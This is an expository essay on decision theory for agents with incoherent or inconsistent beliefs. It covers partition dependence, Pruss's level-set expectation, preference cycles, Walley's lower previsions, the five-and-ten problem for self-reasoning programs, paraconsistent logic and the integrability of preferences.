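Pettigrew finds cases that favour each rule. Consider someone who has a credence of 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation. Under Ramsey's thesis, this person must pay £98 for a bet that pays £100 if the proposition is true. They would risk £98 to gain £2, even though they are equally confident of winning and losing. Under Hedden's rule they should pay no more than £50, which seems much more sensible.

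The case of Dima and Esther is a problem for Hedden's rule. Both have a credence of 0 that it won't rain, but Esther's credence that it will rain is 0.99 and Dima's is 0.01. Under Hedden's rule, both must pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains, because both give the losing case no weight. But Dima could surely refuse to pay £99 on the ground that she thinks rain is only 1% likely. Under Ramsey's thesis, Dima should pay at most £1 and Esther at most £99.

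Hedden's rule gives these results because its prices depend only on the ratio between the two credences. The ratio is a good guide for someone who is equally confident of both sides, but it doesn't show that Dima has almost no confidence in either. Pettigrew suggests that our intuitions in favour of Ramsey's thesis come from dealing with people who, even if somewhat incoherent, become less confident of a proposition as they become more confident of its negation. Those intuitions might not be reliable for someone whose credences in a proposition and its negation are both 0.99. He considers letting an incoherent agent follow either rule, and a narrower compromise in which Ramsey's thesis applies only to bets on a proposition whose negation has a credence of 0.

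Another way to defend Ramsey's thesis is to define an agent's credence as the price at which it is willing to bet. Hedden replies that this treats betting as a special case for no good reason, when a single rule could cover all of an agent's actions, including bets. For an economist, the definition would make credences easy to observe, but it would also make it impossible by definition for an agent to bet at prices that differ from its credences.

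Hedden points out that people can have principled reasons for negation incoherence. In intuitionistic logic, a statement is true only if there is a proof of it, and its negation is true only if there is a refutation. Someone who accepts this logic may doubt that either exists, and so have credences in the statement and its negation that add up to less than 1. Someone who thinks a statement and its negation can both be true may have credences that add up to more than 1.

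### Three bets on the weather

Even an agent whose credences in every proposition and its negation add up to 1 can receive conflicting instructions. Pettigrew shows this with a choice between two bets. The example below adds a third bet, and credences about wind alone. A bettor has these credences about tomorrow's weather:

| | Windy | Not windy | Windy or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
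| No rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rain or no rain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The columns add up correctly, but the rows do not. The bettor's credence in rain is 0.6 when she considers rain alone, but her credences in rain with wind and rain without wind add up to only 0.4.

She must choose one of three bets. For Bet 1 she pays £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and for Bet 2 she pays £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if it doesn't. Bet 3 is a free ticket that pays £2 if it is windy. Her net payoffs in pounds are:

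| | Rain, windy | Rain, not windy | No rain, windy | No rain, not windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +6 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | −4 | +6 | +6 |
| Bet 3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

To apply Hedden's rule, the bettor has to divide the possibilities into cases. Bets 1 and 2 depend only on rain, so she could use the partition into rain and no rain:

- Bet 1: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2
- Bet 2: 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 6 = 0

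She could also use all four kinds of weather:

- Bet 1: 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−4) = 0
- Bet 2: 0.2 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2
- Bet 3: 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1

Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 on the rain partition but worse on the four-way partition. (Pettigrew's draft reverses these two rankings.) Bet 3 has no score on the rain partition, because knowing that it will rain does not determine what the bet pays. It scores 1 on both the windy/not-windy partition and the four-way partition.

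This is partition dependence, a change in an option's expected utility when the same possibilities are divided differently. The bets haven't changed, and each score is a proper average because the credences add up to 1 on both partitions. The incoherence is easiest to see on a mixed partition, such as rain, no rain with wind, and no rain without wind. There the bettor's credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2, like the football fan's credences in a win, a draw and a loss.

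### Is the rule at fault, or the agent?

Pettigrew concludes that "maximise expected utility" cannot be a requirement of rationality for every agent. If the bettor has to choose between Bets 1 and 2, the rule requires her to take each, but she can take only one. He proposes that the rule is a permission instead, so that she may take any bet that has the highest expected utility on some partition.

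Hedden keeps the requirement and argues that the credences are at fault. In his example, exactly one of *A*, *B* and *C* is true. An agent has credence 0.2 in each of them, but 0.8 that *B* or *C* is true. An act has utility 3 if *A* is true and −1 otherwise. If the agent treats *B* and *C* as separate cases, the act's expected utility is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the agent should perform it. If the agent treats them as one case, the expected utility is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the agent should not. Hedden considers both ways of dividing the cases equally legitimate. The credences therefore commit the agent both to acting and to not acting, which in his view shows that they are irrational.

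That is a reasonable verdict on the agent, but it does not help an observer predict what the agent will do, since the bettor still has to take one of the bets. The verdict also weakens Hedden's claim that the formula is as useful for incoherent credences as for coherent ones, because for many incoherent agents the formula gives more than one number for the same act.

Some incoherent agents escape the problem. Pettigrew proves that an agent's credences have the same total on every partition exactly when they are coherent credences multiplied by some constant, greater than 0 and at most 1. Cináed could be an example, because his credences of 0.6 and 0.2 are 0.8 times the coherent credences 0.75 and 0.25. If all his other credences are also 0.8 times coherent ones, including a credence of 0.8 in things that are certain, then every expected utility is 0.8 times what it would be with the coherent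 credences. He therefore ranks options as a coherent person would, whichever partition is used. No such constant exists for the bettor, because her credences add up to 1 on some partitions and 1.2 on another.

### Choosing a partition

An agent whose scores depend on the partition needs a way to choose a partition. Pruss describes two policies. Under one, the agent scores each bet separately, using the coarsest partition (the one with the fewest cases) that settles what that bet pays. Under the other, it compares bets using the coarsest partition that settles what all of them pay.

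If the bettor scores each bet separately, Bets 1, 2 and 3 score 2, 0 and 1, so she takes Bet 1. If she uses one partition for all three bets, she needs the four-way partition, and the scores are 0, 2 and 1, so she takes Bet 2. The two policies rank the bets in opposite orders. If she compares the bets two at a time and chooses a suitable partition for each pair, her preferences can form a cycle because the partition changes from pair to pair.

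Wroński and Godziszewski argue that a bet on rain should be valued using only the credences in rain and no rain. The bettor wins if it rains and loses if it doesn't, so her credences in the ways it might rain are irrelevant. They admit this is debatable and other philosophers have used the finest partition instead. Their argument concerns the value of a single bet, so an agent can't use it to compare a bet on rain with a bet on wind unless she scores every option separately.

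Economists have built models of both kinds of agent. In *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010), an agent has a separate set of preferences for each partition, which represents a way of describing the possibilities to the agent. A single function gives every event a weight, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. The agent divides the weight of each case on the partition by the total for that partition and uses the results as credences. On the mixed weather partition, the bettor's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

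In Ahn and Ergin's model, the partition used to describe the states is given as part of the decision problem. *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (Kopylov 2015) also lets the options determine the partition. If the partition depends on the pair of options being compared, or on the whole menu, the agent's preferences may be intransitive or its choices may violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. If it depends on each option separately, the agent may rank an option below one that is worse in every case.

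The bettor can make this last mistake after a trivial change to Bet 1. Suppose a bookmaker adds a penny to the payoff in every kind of weather, and another penny if it is windy. Call this the sweetened bet. Its payoffs are £6.02 and £6.01 if it rains, and −£3.98 and −£3.99 if it doesn't. The four payoffs are all different, so the coarsest suitable partition is now the four-way one. The score is

0.2 × 6.02 + 0.2 × 6.01 + 0.3 × (−3.98) + 0.3 × (−3.99) = 0.015.

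The original Bet 1 scored 2, so the bettor prefers it to a bet that pays more whatever the weather. Pettigrew proves that any agent that scores options this way can be led to make a mistake like this, unless its credences are coherent credences multiplied by a constant.

### Level-set expectation

Pruss found a formula that avoids both cycles and this kind of mistake for a large class of incoherent agents. The usual formula uses the agent's credence that a bet will pay each amount. The level-set expectation uses its credence that the bet will pay *more* than each amount. If the possible payoffs, from lowest to highest, are *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the level-set expectation is

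*y*₁ + (*y*₂ − *y*₁) × *c*(payoff > *y*₁) + … + (*y*ₙ − *y*ₙ₋₁) × *c*(payoff > *y*ₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the lowest payoff, which it is sure to get, and then adds each further step up, weighted by its credence that the payoff will go beyond the step below. Bet 1 has a lowest payoff of −4 and a single step of 10, which the bettor climbs if it rains. The three bets score:

- Bet 1: −4 + 10 × 0.6 = 2
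- Bet 2: −4 + 10 × 0.4 = 0
- Bet 3: 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1

The bettor therefore prefers Bet 1 to Bet 3 and Bet 3 to Bet 2. Her preferences cannot form a cycle, because each bet's score depends only on its own payoffs, not on the bets she compares it with.

These are the same scores that the bettor got by choosing the coarsest partition for each bet. The two methods agree here because each bet has only two possible payoffs, and her credences in winning and losing add up to 1. The sweetened bet has four payoffs, and there the methods differ:

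−3.99 + 0.01 × *c*(rain or wind) + 9.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.2

The table does not give the bettor's credence that there will be rain or wind, but any value from 0.6 to 1 puts the total between 2.012 and 2.016. The extra pennies therefore raise the score slightly, as they should.

Pruss (2019), in *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, gives a more dramatic example. Someone has credence 0.01 that a coin will land heads and 0.01 that it will land tails, but is certain that it will land one way or the other. A guaranteed $100 is worth $100 under both formulas. If the payment changes to $99 on heads and $101 on tails, the usual formula gives 0.01 × 99 + 0.01 × 101 = $2. (Pruss's post has $1, an arithmetic slip.) The level-set expectation is 99 + 2 × 0.01 = $99.02. In general, if the payoffs of two bets never differ by more than some amount, their level-set expectations differ by no more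 than that amount. Pruss calls the method "harm reduction" for agents with inconsistent credences.

The formula extends to bets with infinitely many possible payoffs. For payoffs that are never negative, the sum becomes an integral:

∫₀^∞ *c*(payoff > *y*) d*y*

If some payoffs are negative, the agent adds a constant large enough to make every payoff non-negative, calculates the integral, and subtracts the constant. For coherent credences, the result is ordinary expected utility.

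Mathematicians call this the Choquet integral, after Gustave Choquet, who studied it in the 1950s. David Schmeidler based a theory of choice on it in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). He wanted to explain why people dislike betting when they don't know the odds, which many economists consider reasonable. Pruss instead applies the same mathematics to agents whose credences are inconsistent.

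The method requires credences to be monotone, which means that if one proposition implies another, the agent's credence in the first is no higher than in the second. It also requires a credence of 0 in impossible propositions and 1 in certain ones. Pruss explains in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that an agent that meets the conditions on impossible and certain propositions always ranks a bet above one that pays less in every case if and only if its credences are also monotone. The bettor's credences are monotone. For example, her credence in rain with wind is 0.2, which is lower than her credence in either rain or wind. The credences of the people who misjudged Linda's chances of being a bank teller would not be monotone. If these people used level-set expectations, they would pay more for a bet on "feminist bank teller" than for one on "bank teller" with the same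 prize.

Level-set expectation does not settle the dispute between Ramsey's thesis and Hedden's rule. When an agent buys a bet, the formula gives the agent's credence in winning times the stake, minus the price, which agrees with Ramsey's thesis. Dima would therefore pay at most £1, which is reasonable, but the person with credences of 0.99 and 0.99 would unreasonably pay £98 to win £100. An agent's selling price can differ from its buying price. If Cináed has credence 1 in propositions that are certain, he would pay up to £60 for the bet on rain but would not sell it for less than £80. Selling it for £65 would leave him with −£35 at worst and £100 more than that if it stays dry, so the formula gives −35 + 100 × 0.2 = −15.

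### Values that do not add up

The main drawback of level-set expectation is that it is not additive. With coherent credences, the expected value of two bets together is the sum of their separate expected values. For the bettor, a ticket that pays £1 if there is rain with wind is worth 20p, and so is a ticket that pays £1 if there is rain without wind. Together the two tickets pay £1 if it rains, but she values a £1 ticket on rain at 60p, not 40p.

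No adjustment to the formula would avoid this. If an agent values a £1 ticket at its credence that the ticket will win, and cares only about the total its tickets pay, then the values it assigns to tickets can be additive only if its credences are.

Without additivity, the bettor also violates one of Savage's conditions, that a preference between two acts must not depend on consequences they share. Suppose she has to choose between these tickets:

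- £1 if there is rain with wind (worth 20p to her)
- £1 if there is neither rain nor wind (worth 30p to her)

She chooses the ticket for dry, still weather over the ticket for rain with wind. Now suppose both tickets also pay £1 if there is rain without wind. The rain-with-wind ticket becomes a ticket on rain, which she values at 60p, and the other becomes a ticket on no wind, which she values at 50p. She now chooses the ticket on rain, although both tickets changed in the same way. Her preferences are complete and transitive and fit a utility function, since every bet has a single score. But no coherent credences could produce them, because rain with wind would have to be less probable than dry, still weather to explain her first choice and more probable to explain her second.

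The same failure can make an agent lose out over two choices in a row. *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (Pruss, 2020) describes someone who has a credence of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails, and is certain that the coin will land on one of them. They first choose between a guaranteed $1 and a bet that pays $3 on heads. The bet has a level-set expectation of only 75 cents, so they take the dollar. They are then offered another guaranteed $1 or a bet that pays $3 on tails, and take the dollar for the same reason. They end up with $2, but the two bets together would have paid $3 however the coin landed. A coherent agent that maximises expected utility never makes a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off than another available series, even if it doesn't know what choices are coming, as long as later offers don't depend on its earlier choices.

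Pruss points out that someone who knew about both choices in advance could avoid the mistake by comparing all four possible plans. Taking both bets scores $3, the most of the four, and they would still want to follow that plan after taking the first bet. He compares this to a chess player who gives up a knight to capture a rook on the next move. He also thinks a situation where foresight is impossible is rather artificial, since in real life the choices available later usually depend on earlier ones.

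IanS, a commenter on Pruss's post, was less willing to excuse the mistake. He argued that level-set expectation is too complicated for most real decisions and is mainly of theoretical interest, as a test of whether credences need to be coherent at all, so a failure in an artificial situation still counts. The method is complicated because an agent with incoherent credences can't work out its credence in "rain or wind" from its other credences, and needs a separate one for every combination of outcomes. For one coin toss and one roll of a die, there are 12 joint outcomes and 4,096 combinations.

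## How can inconsistent beliefs leave no best option?

An option is maximal if the agent strictly prefers no other option to it. A finite menu can lack a maximal option only if the agent's strict preferences form a cycle. Other failures of transitivity still leave at least one maximal option, as Mongin explains in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000). Suppose a bather notices only temperature differences of at least 3°C. She is indifferent between baths at 17°C and 19°C, and between baths at 19°C and 21°C, but she prefers 21°C to 17°C. Her preferences are not transitive, but the baths at 19°C and 21°C are both maximal because she prefers no other bath to either of them.

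### A cycle among the three bets

The bettor's credence in rain is higher than the sum of her credences in rain with wind and rain without wind, and this can give her cyclic preferences. Bet 1 is on rain, Bet 2 on no rain and Bet 3 on wind. Suppose she compares the bets two at a time, each time using the coarsest partition that determines what both bets pay.

| Bets compared | Partition | Scores | She prefers |
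|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | rain, no rain | 2 and 0 | Bet 1 |
| 2 and 3 | all four kinds of weather | 2 and 1 | Bet 2 |
| 3 and 1 | all four kinds of weather | 1 and 0 | Bet 3 |

Whichever bet she considers, she strictly prefers another one, so no bet is maximal and none is optimal.

The cycle arises only if the credences are incoherent and the partition changes from pair to pair. With coherent credences, each bet would have the same score on every partition. The bettor could also avoid the cycle without changing her credences, by always using the four-way partition or by scoring each bet separately. Kopylov describes another way to avoid cycles, in which an agent forms probabilities directly over payoffs instead of over states of the world. Its preferences can then be transitive even if its beliefs depend on how the options are framed.

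The bettor fits Ahn and Ergin's model, in which an agent's credences depend on the partition. They prove that if such an agent maximises expected utility on each partition taken separately, and an observer can learn its preferences on all of them, then its pairwise preferences must contain a cycle. The agent may never face a menu that contains that cycle.

Some sets of bets are still safe from preference cycles. Suppose every ticket pays nothing if it loses, and no two neighbouring tickets in the loop can both win. In Ahn and Ergin's model, the agent then ranks the tickets by the value of the prize times the weight of the winning event, and these products cannot form a cycle. The bettor's tickets don't meet this condition because it can be dry and windy at once.

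Whether an observer sees the cycle may depend on the order of the offers. Ahn and Ergin point out that if a description works by reminding people of a possibility, nobody can make them forget it. Suppose the bettor first chooses between Bets 1 and 2, thinking only about rain, and takes Bet 1. Bet 3 then reminds her of the wind, and she takes Bet 2 over Bet 3 and Bet 3 over Bet 1, which completes the cycle. If she had started with Bets 2 and 3, she would have had the wind in mind throughout, so she would have taken Bet 2 over Bet 1 and no cycle would have appeared.

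An agent with coherent credences can still have cyclic preferences. Mongin discusses a horse race, devised by Blyth in 1972, in which three equally likely kinds of weather produce the finishing orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A gambler prefers backing one horse to another whenever the first is more likely to finish ahead. Horse A has a 2/3 chance of beating B, B has a 2/3 chance of beating C, and C has a 2/3 chance of beating A, so the gambler's preferences form a cycle. The cycle comes from the gambler's rule. A gambler who maximised expected utility would be indifferent between equal bets on the three horses, since each wins in one kind of weather.

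### Comparing the whole menu

The bettor could compare all three bets at once on the four-way partition instead of in pairs, and she would then take Bet 2. This gives her a clear choice from every menu, but it violates contraction consistency, because she would take Bet 1 if only Bets 1 and 2 were on offer.

No preference relation can explain these choices. She rejects Bet 2 when the only alternative is Bet 1, so the relation would have to rank Bet 1 strictly above Bet 2. Bet 2 then could not be maximal on any menu that includes Bet 1. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites Sen's general result that a preference relation explains a choice function exactly when the function satisfies contraction consistency and expansion consistency. Expansion consistency requires an agent who would choose an option from each of two menus to choose it from the combined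 menu too. The bettor meets this condition, but only because no bet wins both of its pairwise comparisons.

The same clash can arise without a cycle. Suppose Bet 3 is replaced with a ticket that costs £6 and pays £1 if it is windy. The bettor prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 and prefers both to the ticket, so Bet 1 wins every pairwise comparison. But the ticket's payoff depends on the wind, so she has to use the four-way partition when it is on the menu, and she takes Bet 2 from the full menu. An observer would see her switch from Bet 1 to Bet 2 when a ticket she never chooses is added. This time she also violates expansion consistency, since she would choose Bet 1 from either pair that contains it but not from the full menu.

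### Beliefs that no possibility satisfies

Contradictory beliefs can leave no maximal option even when no credences are involved. The concert-goer expects to hear the whole of a concert that ends at 11:30 and still catch a train that leaves at 11:00. No possible evening fits all these beliefs. Suppose she counts one option as better than another if it is better in every possibility her beliefs allow. This rule is cautious for someone with consistent beliefs. But because her beliefs allow no possibilities, every option trivially counts as better than every other, so none is maximal.

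An agent's inconsistent beliefs allow no possibilities, and a statement about every member of an empty set is true because no member can make it false. So in every possibility her beliefs allow, booking a hotel room is better than not booking one, and not booking one is better than booking one. Every option is strictly better than every option, including itself, so none is maximal, even on a menu with only one option.

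The result is the opposite if she starts from a weaker comparison. One option now counts as at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every possibility her beliefs allow, and as strictly better if this holds in one direction only. Every option is then at least as good as every other, so none is strictly better and all are optimal. Only the definition has changed, not the concert-goer's beliefs or tastes.

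Both results assume she combines all her beliefs before comparing anything. People with contradictory beliefs often don't, which is how she could turn down both the hotel room and the offer to leave early.

### Probability bounds that no probabilities satisfy

An agent that states ranges instead of exact credences can also have no best option. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* summarises a theory by the statistician Peter Walley, in which an agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each bet, and the two can differ. For a ticket that pays £1 if it wins, the buying price acts as a lower bound on the probability of winning and the selling price as an upper bound.

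Suppose a football fan would pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the home team wins, 20p for one on a draw and 20p for one on a loss. Many sets of probabilities fit these limits, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If his limits are 60p, 30p and 30p instead, no probabilities fit, because they would have to add up to at least 1.2. He would buy the three tickets for 59p, 29p and 29p, a total of £1.17, and lose 17p whatever the result, because exactly one ticket would pay £1. Walley's condition of "avoiding sure loss" rules out such prices by requiring that no combination of purchases the agent would accept is certain to lose money.

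An agent whose beliefs have a milder fault can still choose. Suppose the fan with the lower limits would sell a ticket on a home win only for 90p or more. His other two prices imply that the probability of a home win is at most 0.6, so he should sell for anything above 60p. He has missed a consequence of his prices, but some probabilities are still consistent with all of them. Walley calls his method for working out such consequences natural extension. It assumes that an agent should accept any multiple of a bet it accepts, any combination of such bets, and anything that pays at least as much as one of them.

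If the fan's prices incur a sure loss, these rules commit him to accepting any bet at any price. He accepts a set of three tickets that is certain to lose 17p, so he should accept 10,000 sets, which are certain to lose £1,700. He should then accept anything that loses him less than that, such as paying £1,000 for a blank piece of paper. Because the number of sets has no limit, there is no limit to the price he should pay for anything. Miranda expresses this result by saying that every bet has an infinite buying price.

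De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, compare natural extension to drawing the logical consequences of a set of premises. The comparison fits this case well, since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. (They state the result even for bets that can lose in some cases and never win, but it needs a loss in every case. Someone who accepts a bet that loses only if there is a draw is committed only to other bets that lose nothing unless there is a draw.)

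The fan's preferences collapse in the same way as the concert-goer's. Suppose he strictly prefers option A to option B if he would pay to swap B for A. Because his prices are infinite, he would pay to swap any option for any other, or even for itself, so no option is maximal. If he instead chooses the option with the highest buying price, every option ties for best. Under E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it maximises expected utility for at least one probability function that fits the agent's bounds. No function fits the fan's bounds, so no option is acceptable. Decision theorists usually exclude such cases from the start, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) and *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) both do so.

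### The five-and-ten problem

An agent whose beliefs are all true can have a related problem when it reasons about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a program that must take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program has access to its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the program takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

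The search looks harmless, since taking $10 pays more. But if the program searches for long enough, it proves the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose the statement has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the part about taking $5 is true.
3. It will not take the $10, so the part about taking $10 is also true. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
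4. Therefore, if the statement has a proof, it is true. The program can prove this too.
5. By a theorem that Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer does not help the program, because the proof contains no mistake.

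The claim about the $10 is true because no possibility could make it false, which is also why each of the concert-goer's options was better than all the others. The program can also prove from its environment's code that if it takes $10, it gets $10. It can therefore prove conditionals that rank the $10 both above and below the $5. But the concert-goer's beliefs rule out every possibility, while the program's rule out only those in which it takes the $10. The program's beliefs are consistent, and it has a definite choice, though a bad one.

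Savage's theory avoids the problem because every act has a consequence in every state, including acts the agent won't choose. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people outside the program can do the same thing by imagining a different program in its place. But the program is part of the world it reasons about, and has no obvious way to separate its action from everything else.

Using probabilities does not solve the problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating its expected payoff from taking it requires dividing by zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain, it can do the calculation, but the result may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It always turns left, solely because it expects that if it turned right, it would be damaged and would do other harmful things.

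A more promising remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what really happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this with the "chicken rule", which makes an agent that relies on proofs immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a random action can have different results from a deliberate one. A security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but an employer who can predict the guard's behaviour will not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

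Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other player will cooperate. If the program plays against a copy of itself and the limit on proof length is high enough, Löb's theorem guarantees that both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Reasoning about oneself can produce outright contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referring statements. For example, suppose an agent is certain that it never believes a contradiction. It is then certain that if it believes a given contradiction, that contradiction is true, because it is certain that the "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, it believes the contradiction.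 Like the concert-goer, and unlike the program that takes the $5, this agent has ruled out every possibility. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### Does a paraconsistent logic restore a ranking?

A paraconsistent logic allows someone to reason from contradictory premises without being able to conclude every statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives Alan Weir's example of a leader who believes that war is always wrong, but whose country must go to war. Classical logic would allow the leader to conclude that they may as well bomb civilians. The standard derivation of any statement B starts with a statement A and infers "A or B". Since the leader also accepts "not A", B follows. Many paraconsistent logics reject this last inference, called disjunctive syllogism.

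Another approach is to reason only from consistent groups of beliefs. Any two of the concert-goer's three beliefs are consistent with each other. Suppose she will stay to the end of the concert, and can book a room for £80, the same room through an agency for £100, or nothing. From her beliefs about the two times, she concludes that she will miss the train, so either booking is better than nothing. If she sets aside her belief about one of the times and keeps her belief that she will catch the train, booking nothing is best.

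The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which a conclusion follows if at least one consistent group of premises supports it. In this version, the concert-goer prefers the £80 room to nothing, nothing to the £80 room, and the £80 room to the £100 one. She no longer has reason to believe absurdities, such as that paying £100 is better than paying £80, but each option is still worse than some other option, so none is maximal.

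She does better if she accepts only the preferences that every pair of beliefs supports. She then prefers the £80 room to the £100 one and leaves her other comparisons open, so the £80 room and no room are both maximal. This partial ranking is sensible, but it does not settle whether she should book. The approach also requires her contradiction to be spread across several beliefs. If she had a single belief that the train both leaves at 11:00 and doesn't, no consistent group of beliefs could include it.

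She could instead allow for impossible evenings on which a contradiction is true, so that her beliefs no longer rule out everything. But to rank her options, she would need to know how much she would value a hotel room on an evening when she both catches her train and misses it, and a logic does not determine that value.

A similar change could help the football fan. The first paraconsistent logic, which Jaśkowski developed in 1948, keeps conflicting claims apart because "A and B" doesn't follow from "A" and "B" separately. The fan could likewise drop the rule that he must accept any combination of bets he accepts individually. He would still buy each ticket separately, but he would no longer have to pay £1,000 for a blank piece of paper. However, he would also lose some reasonable inferences. For example, his prices of 29p for a draw and 29p for a loss would no longer commit him to paying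 58p for a ticket that wins on either.

Relevant logics are the most useful paraconsistent logics for the five-and-ten problem, because they require a real connection between A and B for "if A, then B" to hold. The program could not infer "if I take $10, I get $0" just from the fact that it won't take the $10, but it could still infer "if I take $10, I get $10", because its environment's code connects the two. That would block this spurious proof, but the program would also need a logic strong enough for its other reasoning about code.

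None of these changes would remove the bettor's cycle, because she reached it by arithmetic and never inferred anything from a contradiction.

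## When do small trades fail to fit any utility function?

The bettor chose between three separate bets, but many agents can change their holdings a little at a time, as when a gambler moves a pound from one horse to another. Each small trade that an agent accepts or refuses is evidence of the rates at which it will exchange one thing for another. If all these rates derive from one utility function, economists call the agent's preferences integrable. Beliefs that shift with an agent's holdings can make its preferences non-integrable, even if its credences are coherent at every moment.

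### Exchange rates and slopes

A bundle *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) lists how much an agent holds of each of three goods, and *g*(*x*) = (*g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃) lists how much the agent values a little more of each good when it holds *x*. Only the ratios between the numbers in *g*(*x*) matter. If these numbers are 3, 2 and 2, the agent is indifferent between 2 extra grams of the first good and 3 extra grams of the second. A small trade that changes the three amounts by *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ is a gain for the agent if *g*₁*v*₁ + *g*₂*v*₂ + *g*₃*v*₃ is positive.

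Suppose the agent maximises a utility function *u*. The value of a little more of one good is then the slope of *u* as the amount of that good increases. The list of all three slopes is the gradient of *u*, written ∇*u*. The agent's exchange rates must equal the ratios of these slopes, so at every bundle

*g*(*x*) = *λ*(*x*) ∇*u*(*x*),

where *λ*(*x*) is some positive number. It can vary from bundle to bundle because trades reveal only ratios.

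The factor *λ* matters even with two horses. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the pounds a gambler will receive if the first or second horse wins, and suppose his values are (1 + *a*·*x*₂, 1), where *a* is a positive number. Increasing *x*₂ raises his value for money on the first horse, but increasing *x*₁ does not change his value for money on the second. These values cannot be the slopes of any function, because the two effects would then have to be equal. But dividing both values by 1 + *a*·*x*₂ keeps their ratio the same and makes them the slopes of *u* = *x*₁ + ln(1 + *a*·*x*₂)/*a*, so the gambler's preferences are integrable.

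### The test for three goods

With three goods, there may be no factor that turns the values into slopes. To find out, we first calculate the curl of *g*, which compares the effects that each pair of goods have on each other's value:

curl *g* = (∂*g*₃/∂*x*₂ − ∂*g*₂/∂*x*₃, ∂*g*₁/∂*x*₃ − ∂*g*₃/∂*x*₁, ∂*g*₂/∂*x*₁ − ∂*g*₁/∂*x*₂)

We then multiply each entry by the matching entry of *g* and add up the results. The preferences are integrable only if the total is zero at every bundle:

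*g* · curl *g* = 0

A utility maximiser always passes the test. The curl of a gradient is zero, so if *g* = *λ*∇*u*, the curl of *g* is ∇*λ* × ∇*u*. This is at right angles to ∇*u*, and therefore to *g*, so *g* · curl *g* = 0. Conversely, if smoothly varying exchange rates pass the test everywhere, Frobenius's theorem guarantees a suitable utility function near each bundle. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) gives the version for more goods, in which the same equation must hold for every three of them.

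With two goods, small trades always pass the test. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ depend only on *x*₁ and *x*₂, the curl can be non-zero only in its third entry, where *g* is zero, so the dot product of *g* and its curl is zero. Geometrically, the small trades that leave the agent indifferent at any bundle lie along a single line, and we can draw an indifference curve by following that line from bundle to bundle. With three goods, the indifferent trades at each bundle form a small piece of a plane, and a utility function exists only if these pieces join up into smooth surfaces. They may instead tilt like the steps of a spiral staircase, so that a path that follows them round ends above or below its starting point.

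### A racegoer with a superstition

An earlier racegoer became more confident of a horse after buying a ticket on it. Consider a second racegoer at a race with three horses, in stalls 1, 2 and 3. She thinks that backing a horse brings luck to the horse in the stall before it, and that backing horse 1 brings luck to horse 3. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the pounds she will receive if each horse wins, the weights she gives to the three results are

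*g* = (1 + *a*·*x*₂, 1 + *a*·*x*₃, 1 + *a*·*x*₁),

where *a* measures the strength of the superstition. Her credence in each horse is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights, so her credences always add up to 1. Her utility is linear in money, and she judges each small trade by the credences she has at the time. An extra pound if horse 1 wins is therefore worth her current credence in horse 1, and her weights are also her exchange rates. (It makes no difference whether we test the weights or the credences, since multiplying *g* by a positive factor multiplies the total by the square of that factor.)

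Each entry of the curl is −*a*, because each weight rises with one other holding and nothing offsets it. The total is

*g* · curl *g* = −*a*(1 + *a*·*x*₂) − *a*(1 + *a*·*x*₃) − *a*(1 + *a*·*x*₁) = −*a*(3 + *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)).

If *a* is positive, this is negative at every bundle, so no utility function explains her trades.

For example, suppose *a* is 0.1 and she starts with £20 on horse 1 and £10 on each of the others.

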